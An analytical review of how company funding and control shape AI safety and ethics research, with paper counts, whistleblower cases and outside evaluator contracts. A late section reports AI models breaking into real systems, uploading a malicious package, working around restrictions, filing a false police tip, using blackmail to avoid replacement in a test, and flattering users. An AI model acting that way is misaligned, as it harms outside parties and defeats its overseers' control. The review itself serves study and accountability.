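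The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and on testing and evaluation. Strauss and colleagues describe both as mainly pre-release research. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Safety and reliability still made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers than of the universities', at 16 percent compared with 12 percent.

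The categories account for some of the concentration. The definition of alignment is labelled "Pre-Deployment", but it includes deception and other behaviour that also occurs in released products. The model also classified several papers on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as alignment. Strauss and colleagues give no error rate for this sorting. They also left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's risks and test results, so the count omits some of the companies' published work on risk.

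They claim that companies "severely neglect" the behavioural and business risks of AI in use. They searched all their generative AI papers for keywords in eight high-stakes areas and found 67 of 1,527 corporate papers (4 percent) and 217 of 3,578 academic papers (6 percent). They divided each paper's credit among its authors' institutions, so the counts are sums of fractions. The last column of the table shows how many of the papers in each area were about safety or reliability.

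| Area | Corporate papers | Share of corporate total | Academic papers | Share of academic total | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% | 26% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% | 55% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% | 85% |
| Effects on behaviour | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% | 38% |
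| Commercial uses | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% | 94% |

If we treat the fractional counts as ordinary papers, the gap of 1.7 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 3.0, so it is probably not just chance. But the gap comes almost entirely from medicine and misinformation. Without those two areas, both groups are at about 3 percent. On accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, the companies published at twice the universities' rate.

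Several of the universities have medical schools, which is probably enough to explain much of the gap in medicine. The keywords also capture papers that have little to do with risk. For example, a paper on summarising hospital records with a language model would count as medical. Only about a quarter of the medical papers concerned safety or reliability.

These figures are too weak to support "severely neglect", at least as a criticism of companies in particular, but they do suggest that neither group published much on some important risks. The search found only 22 papers on effects on behaviour and none on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, although people had already sued a chatbot company over such harms. The shortage is more embarrassing for companies, because they have far better data on their users than universities do. Counting papers cannot settle how much research these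 risks deserve, because that is a value judgement.

Money is only one possible reason for the companies' priorities. Strauss and colleagues also mention the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which would give anyone who holds it good reason to study models before release, whoever pays. In *Studying People to Study AI*, a survey of 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviews with 17, participants blamed the shortage of research on human subjects mainly on a lack of time, money and access to subjects. Technical researchers also tended to value such research less. Most participants were academics, so these obstacles could help explain why universities publish so little on persuasion or addiction.

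The critics also had funders and interests. Strauss and colleagues received money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and acknowledged it on the first page. They work for the AI Disclosures Project, which was likely to recommend more disclosure. One of them, Tim O'Reilly, is also affiliated with O'Reilly Media, a publisher, and publishers have a stake in copyright, one of the eight areas. These ties don't make the counts wrong, but a foundation, like a company, can select researchers who share its concerns.

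### Few firms and narrow topics

In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), Ahmed, Das and colleagues took 1,771 firms that held at least one American AI patent and collected their peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022. Of the 519 firms that published any AI research, 34.5 percent published on *responsible AI*, meaning the ethical, social and legal questions that AI raises.

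That percentage sounds worse than it is, because a firm with a single AI paper counts as much as Google. Suppose that 2.5 percent of all AI papers concern responsible AI, the reference rate in the researchers' charts. A firm that published ten AI papers on random topics would then have a 78 percent chance of publishing none on responsible AI (0.975¹⁰).

In a fairer comparison, between the 100 most productive firms and 100 leading universities, responsible AI still made up a smaller share of the firms' AI research on average, although IBM, Google and Microsoft published at rates comparable to elite universities. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with an industry author rose from 29 to 37 percent at ten general AI conferences but stayed between about 20 and 23 percent at three responsible AI conferences. Even so, half of the 50 most cited papers from those three conferences had an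 author from industry.

Ahmed and colleagues also compared the topics of 391 papers written only by industry researchers with those of 10,408 written only by academics. The industry papers concentrated on bias, algorithmic fairness and ways to explain a model's output, and mentioned human rights and environmental harm less often. A company can fix a biased model and still sell it, but researchers studying human rights might conclude that it should not sell the model at all. This difference in topics is the best evidence in these counts that corporate research leans towards questions whose answers would still allow deployment.

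Ahmed and colleagues classified the papers with a program trained on papers from the three responsible AI conferences. They checked 500 of its decisions by hand and found 92.4 percent correct. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when one category is rare. If 2.5 percent of papers were about responsible AI, a program that never applied that label would be right 97.5 percent of the time. They also ran a more useful check, repeating the analysis with expert-chosen keywords and with a Google language model, and the gap between firms and universities remained.

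All three methods could still share a bias towards academic ideas of what counts. Academics write most of the papers at the conferences that supplied the training examples. Suppose the true rate were 2.5 percent for both groups, but the program recognised 90 percent of the academics' papers and 70 percent of the companies'. It would report 2.25 percent for academics and 1.75 percent for companies, even though the true rates were equal. Keywords from experts who publish at those conferences could introduce a similar error.

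Definitions may also explain why other counts are more favorable to companies. Strauss and colleagues included alignment and testing, where large companies are strong, and found that companies devoted a larger share of their output to safety than universities did. Hagendorff and Meding searched machine learning papers for terms related to social impact and found them no less often in industry papers than in academic ones. This does not contradict Ahmed and colleagues' finding, because mentioning social impact takes much less commitment than writing a whole paper about it.

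Ahmed and colleagues also used more than 32 million citations from patents to scientific papers to check whether research on responsible AI reached products. Industry patents rarely cited this research, which suggests that companies made little use of it in their inventions. But patents are an imperfect test, because companies don't patent a decision to cancel a product, or many of the changes they make to how they use a product.

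### Citations and attention

In Holman and Bruner's model, sponsored researchers gain influence because newcomers see more of their work. Several counts suggest that industry-backed research attracts more attention. In one comparison, social media papers with industry ties had roughly twice the impact of the others across academic citations, news stories and policy documents. Gnewuch and colleagues examined 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. The median paper with industry funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

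Their headline comparison is less reliable. They report that 12 percent of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4 percent of papers with other funding. They calculated these figures by dividing each group's *h-index* by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. The index was 570 for industry-funded papers and 893 for the others, so a paper needed at least 570 citations to count in the first group and 893 in the second. The h-index also tends to grow more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing one by the other favours the smaller, industry-funded group.

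Gnewuch and colleagues also describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, because it cites other industry-funded papers more often than average. But the tendency to cite papers from the same funding group was even stronger among papers with other funding and papers with none.

The difference in median citations is real, but its cause is unclear. Companies have more computing power and release software that other researchers use and therefore cite. They also recruit well-known academics. The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133, which corresponds to about 2 percent of the variation. (Gnewuch and colleagues give 13.3 percent, apparently because they did not square the correlation.)

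### What academics say they do

Counts of papers cannot show how a researcher responded to a funder. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics from university AI networks in the United States, Britain and Australia for *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*. Some said they had adjusted their research agendas to fit industry's interests. Others resisted by arguing against narrow definitions of AI, or made their work look closer to what companies wanted.

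One interviewee described humanities researchers rebranding themselves as AI ethics researchers because that was where the money was. Another said that, given a free choice, they would have had a career more like that of "a traditional humanities scholar". Rebranding is a problem for anyone who classifies papers by title and abstract. If a philosopher renames a project on responsibility "AI ethics" but does the same work, the count records a change of topic that did not happen. The count can also miss a real change, when a researcher drops an awkward question but keeps the topic.

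Public research funders and universities added to the pressure from companies by rewarding partnerships with industry, and some academics saw such partnerships as essential to their careers. A paper funded only by public money may therefore also reflect what industry wants. Several interviewees worried more that companies would lose interest in their research than that companies would distort it.

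The interviews are better evidence of pressure than any of the counts, because interviewees described changing their plans. They do not show how common such changes are, since Berman and colleagues recruited partly through personal referrals and reported themes without saying how many people mentioned each. People may also miss changes in their own judgement, as the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment did.

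### From topics to framing

Topic counts show which subjects researchers publish on, but framing also depends on the questions they ask about each subject. Two papers on false headlines would fall into the same cluster even if one was about how to make users more careful and the other was about whether a platform should let posts spread so fast. A count of responsible AI papers would similarly combine a study of how to make facial recognition fairer with a study of whether the police should use it.

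Access to data affects which topics researchers study and what questions they ask. A researcher who wants to know how a platform's design changes behaviour may need the platform's permission, and the company decides what data to share. Isabelle Freiling, a communication researcher, asked in the University of Utah's *the elephant in the room for science communication* whether researchers are finding true results or "what platforms wants us to find". A shortage of papers on a topic could therefore mean that companies refused to share data, even if they funded no one.

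Companies also do research that never appears in the counts. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies employ large teams of researchers who face little outside scrutiny. A company that studies addiction but doesn't publish the results has the same count of publications on the subject as one that doesn't study it.

The blind coding and before-and-after comparisons that would work for bioethics papers would also test framing here, if the coders recorded which causes and remedies each paper considered. Even they would miss questions that never got past the planning stage. In internal messages that became public through a lawsuit, Meta researchers asked whether the company's lawyers would approve a study of young people if it "only included questions about social support/positive outcomes", as O'Connor (2026) reports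 in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*

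## Documented cases: AI and platform companies studying their own products

Companies hold most of the evidence about their own products. Outsiders usually learn what happened to an unwelcome finding only when someone leaves the company or hands over documents, so these cases, like the bioethics ones, cannot show how common the problem is.

### Children in virtual reality

In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees alleged that the company had deleted or doctored internal research showing that children, some of them ten or younger, encountered grooming, sexual harassment and violence in its virtual reality and other products. Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents the employees, announced that they had made disclosures to Congress and two federal regulators.

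The most specific allegation, reported in TechRepublic's *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?*, is that a supervisor ordered the deletion of a recorded interview. Two researchers said that in the interview, a teenager described users of Meta's headsets sexually harassing his younger brother "numerous times". One of them, Sattizahn, also reported an instruction not to collect data that could cause the company trouble with regulators. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reported that the group told Congress lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive studies since 2021.

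Meta replied that it may have deleted some material for privacy reasons and that other allegations were false. Its spokesperson, Dani Lever, said the company had approved 180 studies related to virtual reality since 2022, some on young people's safety. Lever accused the critics of stitching a few examples together to fit a "predetermined and false narrative", according to Briefly's *Meta hid harms to children from VR products, whistleblowers allege*.

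The privacy explanation is plausible for the recording, since US law restricts what companies may collect about children under 13 without a parent's consent. But Meta could have kept an anonymous note of what the teenager said. The 180 studies show that research continued, but not that researchers were free to choose their questions. If managers did tell staff not to collect certain data, no report on it would exist for an investigator to find. Comparing the researchers' first proposals with the versions the lawyers approved would be a better test.

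Senator Blackburn's office reports in *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* that senators asked Meta how it reviews research proposals. In 2026, Senator Grassley wrote to the company about alleged continuing retaliation against whistleblowers and asked for a reply by 5 August.

### Google and the paper on language models

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru is easier to assess because both sides' e-mails became public. In 2020 Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" with several Google colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington.

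MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised a draft of the paper. The draft warned that large language models use a great deal of energy, learn from more text than anyone can check for bias, and produce fluent writing that can fool people. It also argued that companies' pursuit of larger models drew effort away from other research, such as work with smaller, carefully chosen datasets. Google's search engine already relied on a language model, so the draft reopened the question of whether to use the technology after the company had largely settled it.

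Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper one day before a conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said the reviewers then decided that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review, and Google accepted her resignation.

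In her own e-mail, Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Two months later, a senior manager told her to retract it by the following week. She learned the objections only when her manager offered to read them to her from a confidential document. Gebru also denied resigning. According to Information Age, she said she had asked for "simple conditions" and planned to respond after her holiday.

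Both accounts of how much notice Google had could be accurate, because telling publicists about a planned paper is different from submitting the finished text. Dean's complaint about missing research is a less convincing reason to withdraw the paper. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the work on efficiency and bias, and Bender was willing to add more. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review".

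Google and Timnit Gebru disagree about whether she resigned or was fired, but neither disputes that Google would not let its ethicists publish "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as submitted. For commissioned ethics research, that refusal matters more than how she left. The paper still appeared in March 2021, with an acknowledgement that some authors' employer had required them to remove their names. Emily Bender, who had tenure at a university, could sign it without risking her job.

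### OpenAI's economists and safety researchers

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarised a WIRED report. At least one other member of the economic research team also left. Anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing on job losses and preferred positive results, such as an estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

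OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects, but that because it also puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". His statement could mean that OpenAI should fix problems as well as describe them, or that it should avoid publishing problems it has not fixed. The press accounts do not identify any study that OpenAI withheld, so outsiders cannot tell which meaning OpenAI acted on.

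The team's reporting line gives some reason for concern, because the executive who oversees its research also manages the political relationships that the research could damage. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

The economists had previously belonged to a group led by Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, and that he had helped to write OpenAI's, but that for him they had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, because he had found it difficult to be impartial about OpenAI while working closely with its people every day. This happened without anyone threatening him, much as the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment leaned towards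 whichever side had hired them.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

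An AI company has good reasons to protect sensitive information, and outsiders do not know exactly what the researchers shared. OpenAI could also have applied a genuine rule more strictly because it disliked these conversations. To find out, an investigator would need to know how the company treated other employees who broke the same rule. Even a justified dismissal could make colleagues more cautious if they did not know what they were allowed to share.

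### The 2020 election studies

In 2020, a group of academics, whom the company could not fire, negotiated unusually strong terms for studying Facebook and Instagram. The company, now called Meta, agreed to run experiments with consenting users during the US presidential campaign and to pay the costs. The academics proposed the questions and designs, which Meta could reject only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Academic lead authors had the final say on the analysis and text, and Meta could not block the results.

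The academics who worked with Meta on its 2020 election research took no money for the project, as Meta emphasised in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), but some had other ties to the company. In one of the resulting papers, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), nine of the 22 academic authors declared financial links to Meta, such as consulting, grants or shares. The paper's ten non-academic authors were current or former Meta employees.

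Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the Meta 2020 US election research partnership as an outsider and spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the academics had only "independence by permission" and that other collaborations should not copy the arrangement. He explained why in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

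The academics could not handle individual users' raw data because they had refused to become temporary Meta employees. Instead, they checked the code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else. The academics asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the academics could have used network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

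Meta also restricted the questions researchers could study. Some academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta would allow only changes that needed no new engineering, such as switching off an account or showing posts in chronological order. Building new features might count as a practical difficulty under the agreement, but without them the project could measure the effects of Facebook's existing design much more easily than it could show that a better one was possible.

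The company influenced the order of publication too. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects. Experiments were also quicker to analyse and more likely to get into leading journals, so the academics had their own reasons to agree. The first four papers, published in July 2023, led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation.

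Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, said the experiments added to evidence that the platforms' key features do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed they did. *Science* and some of the academics also objected to Meta's interpretation. The academics' contract gave them control over the papers but not over Meta's publicity, though they persuaded Meta to delay Clegg's statement, which it had wanted to release before the papers.

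Wagner expected some later papers to look less favourable to Meta. One of them, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found no detectable effects from removing political advertisements for six weeks before the election.

### A vote effect that missed the threshold

Allcott and colleagues studied what happened when people stopped using the platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and randomly chose 27 percent to receive $150 for staying away for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 for staying away for one week.

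To measure votes, the researchers gave each participant a score of 1 for voting for Trump, −1 for Biden and 0 for anyone else or not voting. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026 (95 percent interval 0.005 to 0.046). That is what would happen if 13 of every 1,000 participants switched from Trump to Biden, or if 26 of every 1,000 would have voted for Trump but stayed at home. (Allcott and colleagues express these figures as 1.3 and 2.6 percent of Trump voters, but the score is an average over all participants.)

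The *p*-value for this effect was 0.015. If leaving Facebook made no difference to how people voted, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 1.5 percent of the time. On its own, this result would count as statistically significant under the usual threshold of *p* below 0.05.

But the researchers tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. If leaving had no effect on any of them and the 16 tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 percent. Researchers who test many outcomes normally use a stricter standard to avoid such false positives.

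Allcott and colleagues limited the *false discovery rate*, the share of results declared significant that would be false on average. In the simplest method, researchers rank the *p*-values from smallest to largest, multiply each by the number of tests and divide by its rank. The vote effect had the third-smallest of the 16, which gives 0.015 × 16 / 3, or 0.08. The researchers used a slightly more sensitive method and got 0.076. They had committed themselves in advance to a limit of 0.05, so they reported that the effect was not significant. (The adjusted value does not mean that there is a 7.6 percent chance that the effect is zero.)

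Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that research on Meta's benefits has been held to a lower standard. In a 2010 study of Facebook and well-being, company researchers accepted *p*-values below 0.1. Research reporting that Facebook raised voter turnout used the usual 0.05 threshold, though the turnout effect would have met either threshold.

The comparison does not show that anyone chose the stricter rule to hide this result. The academics had the final say on the analysis plan and registered it in September 2020, before they had the data. They mentioned the vote effect in the paper's summary and wrote that an effect that size could matter in a close election. The older studies had mostly different authors, who probably had less reason to expect scrutiny.

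The correction still made Facebook look better. Without it, two other unflattering results would have counted as significant: people who left Facebook became slightly less hostile to the other party (*p* = 0.049) and better at recognising misinformation (*p* = 0.012). Two of the results that remained significant were more favourable to the company, showing that Facebook users knew more about the news and took part in more political activity, mostly online. This could easily be because those effects were larger. But a company that requires stronger evidence to report harm than to report benefits will build up a flattering record over the years, even if each paper is defensible.

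The design may also have concealed harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a break of a few weeks may not undo effects that built up over years, and that someone who leaves still lives among people who use the platform. Allcott and colleagues acknowledged both limits. A longer experiment would help with the first, but addressing the second would require removing whole communities from Facebook.

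### Emergency changes during the experiment

Another experiment in the project compared Facebook's usual algorithm, which selects and orders the posts people see, with a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower with the algorithm. Readers could reasonably conclude that the algorithm protected people from misinformation.

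During the experiment, however, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the news feed to limit false claims about election fraud. The *Science* paper did not mention them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) uses another dataset from Meta to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in the period around these changes.

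Suppose untrustworthy content made up 10 percent of the chronological feed and 5.9 percent of the algorithmic one, which is 41 percent less. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent, that share would normally have been 5.9 / 0.76, or 7.8 percent, which is 22 percent less than the chronological feed's. This is a rough illustration, because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and covered different dates. A surge in election misinformation could also have affected the estimate.

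Registering the analysis in advance could not prevent this problem, because the academics' plan did not bind Meta's engineers. An attempt to limit false claims about a disputed election is enough to explain Meta's changes, and Bagchi and colleagues do not show that Meta made them to influence the study. But they warn that a platform could change its algorithm to look better while researchers are watching. Outsiders also needed Meta's data to discover the problem, and Meta had not updated that dataset since 2022.

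### Company grants to outside researchers

Companies also fund outside researchers. In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. The announcement already named the philosopher Christoph Lütge as director and described the institute as independent. Its researchers later published on subjects such as how self-driving cars should distribute risk among road users, work that doesn't make a social media company look better or worse. But unlike Purdue's endowment in Kansas City, the gift would run out, which gave the institute a reason not to offend its donor.

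In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on *superalignment*, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI chose the recipients, and the programme was a better fit for researchers who wanted to solve that problem than for those who thought nobody should build such systems. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its own superalignment team after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had taken second place to products. Grants to outside researchers are therefore poor evidence of a company's internal priorities.

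OpenAI made a smaller grant of $1 million over three years to Duke University, for work by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that they aimed to train algorithms to predict people's moral judgements in medicine, law and business. Sinnott-Armstrong had studied the subject before OpenAI funded it, so OpenAI seems to have selected an existing line of research. The researchers could find that algorithms predict moral judgements badly, but that would not settle whether anyone should use such predictions to make decisions.

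Four AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropists created the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, first administered it, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, later took over. Pooling the money makes researchers less dependent on any one company, but all four companies would benefit from research that makes their models easier to sell safely.

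Companies have the least control over who gets funded in The Alignment Project, the British fund that OpenAI supports without choosing the recipients. This removes the most direct way for a company to favour researchers who agree with it. But the fund pays for alignment research, so a researcher who doubts that advanced AI should be built would have to seek funding elsewhere.

OpenAI kept more control over the Economic Research Exchange, which it launched in June 2026 for outside economists. OpenAI (2026) said it would judge proposals partly by their fit with the programme's priorities, and projects would have defined milestones and review processes. In the announcement, OpenAI promised independent evidence but did not specify whether it could delay or block a paper. The first researchers joined only that summer, so it is too early to judge the results.

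### When companies report their own failures

Companies sometimes publish embarrassing findings about their own products. In September 2026, Anthropic released *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examined four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

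Anthropic judged that the models' behaviour was misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic could have blamed the configuration error alone, but it clearly reached an unfavourable verdict on its own product, although it also chose which evidence to publish.

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was a real change, but it did not apply to the models customers were using. One model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two months it took to detect and report this "unacceptable".

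In an earlier report, published in May 2025 on the day it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that the model had resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs of one test. In that invented scenario, the model learned that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards than before, but those were meant to prevent its use in making weapons, especially biological ones. The company had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, which is a reasonable argument for release, and publishing the result allowed readers to disagree with that decision.

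In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days after public complaints. The company admitted that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because other tests and user trials looked good. It promised to treat such problems as possible grounds for blocking future releases, but only after users had confirmed the testers' doubts.

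The motives for publishing are mixed. Admitting to incidents can be expensive, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on another company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation. But warnings about powerful AI can help a company that wants regulation its competitors would find harder to meet. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as eWeek reported. Even if Sacks is right about the motive, the incidents still happened, and other researchers can still use the reports.

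The largest change came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so by the company's own account the September report did not cause it, though the report may have made the decision easier to defend internally.

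A company could make the connection between test results and releases clearer by stating before a test which results would stop a release. Anthropic had once committed unilaterally to pausing under certain conditions, but it dropped those commitments in February 2026. It did pause releases nine months later, but at its own discretion, and it could resume them at its own discretion too.

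## Contracts and funding records of outside AI evaluators

Anthropic paused its releases based on its own judgement of its models. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. The agreements that followed show how each company could influence a report, but they don't show whether either company did so.

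Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In October Anthropic announced terms without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out in November. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

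So Anthropic withheld more when it had less power to do so, probably because METR had seen more. The earlier reviewers read only one internal document and had little confidential information to disclose. A veto can also affect a report even if it is never used, if the writers soften a criticism in advance. That change would not appear in any contract or list of redactions.

### What the agreements allow

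METR has unusually broad access at Anthropic. Six of its staff work in the company's offices and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions only in categories defined in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls into one. In November METR described this power more broadly, as a right to redact any non-public information. METR may tell readers that Anthropic redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it.

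Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, because a report on how AI speeds up AI research could easily help a competitor. The same redactions could also remove evidence that would alarm a regulator. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This helps, but METR said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

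In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares their terms with those at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Access | Questions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
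| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Risk assessments, including reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | No veto; Anthropic can redact |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Meant to be comparable to an employee's | Tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards | No agreed standard for reporting |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; limited contact with employees | Four agreed questions about models subverting control | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
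| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions from one large training run | METR sets priorities within that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | How well OpenAI's tests capture bad behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

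Only some of these evaluators take money from the companies they assess. Transluce accepts no payment for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. SE Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

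An unpaid evaluator may still have little choice over what to study. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors two months before it signed the agreements. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. METR can choose its own searches and experiments, but only within the agreed training run. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

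The agreed questions could produce answers that OpenAI would find very awkward. Apollo, for example, will ask whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for undermining human control and whether models have tried to do so inside the company. But none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI should train or release a given model. If Transluce finds that the company's tests miss deception, OpenAI will decide whether that is a reason to hold a model back.

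### Talking to employees

Critics of OpenAI's programme objected most to its limits on evaluators' conversations with employees. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

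Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning about a model. Apollo could publish this if it found the warning in the records it can see. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

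Such a rule is defensible, because employees can be wrong and a company should have a chance to correct them. But it gives OpenAI the most control over the kind of evidence that mattered most at Meta, where researchers described instructions that the company disputes. Employees may also be reluctant to talk if they know Apollo might ask OpenAI to confirm what they say.

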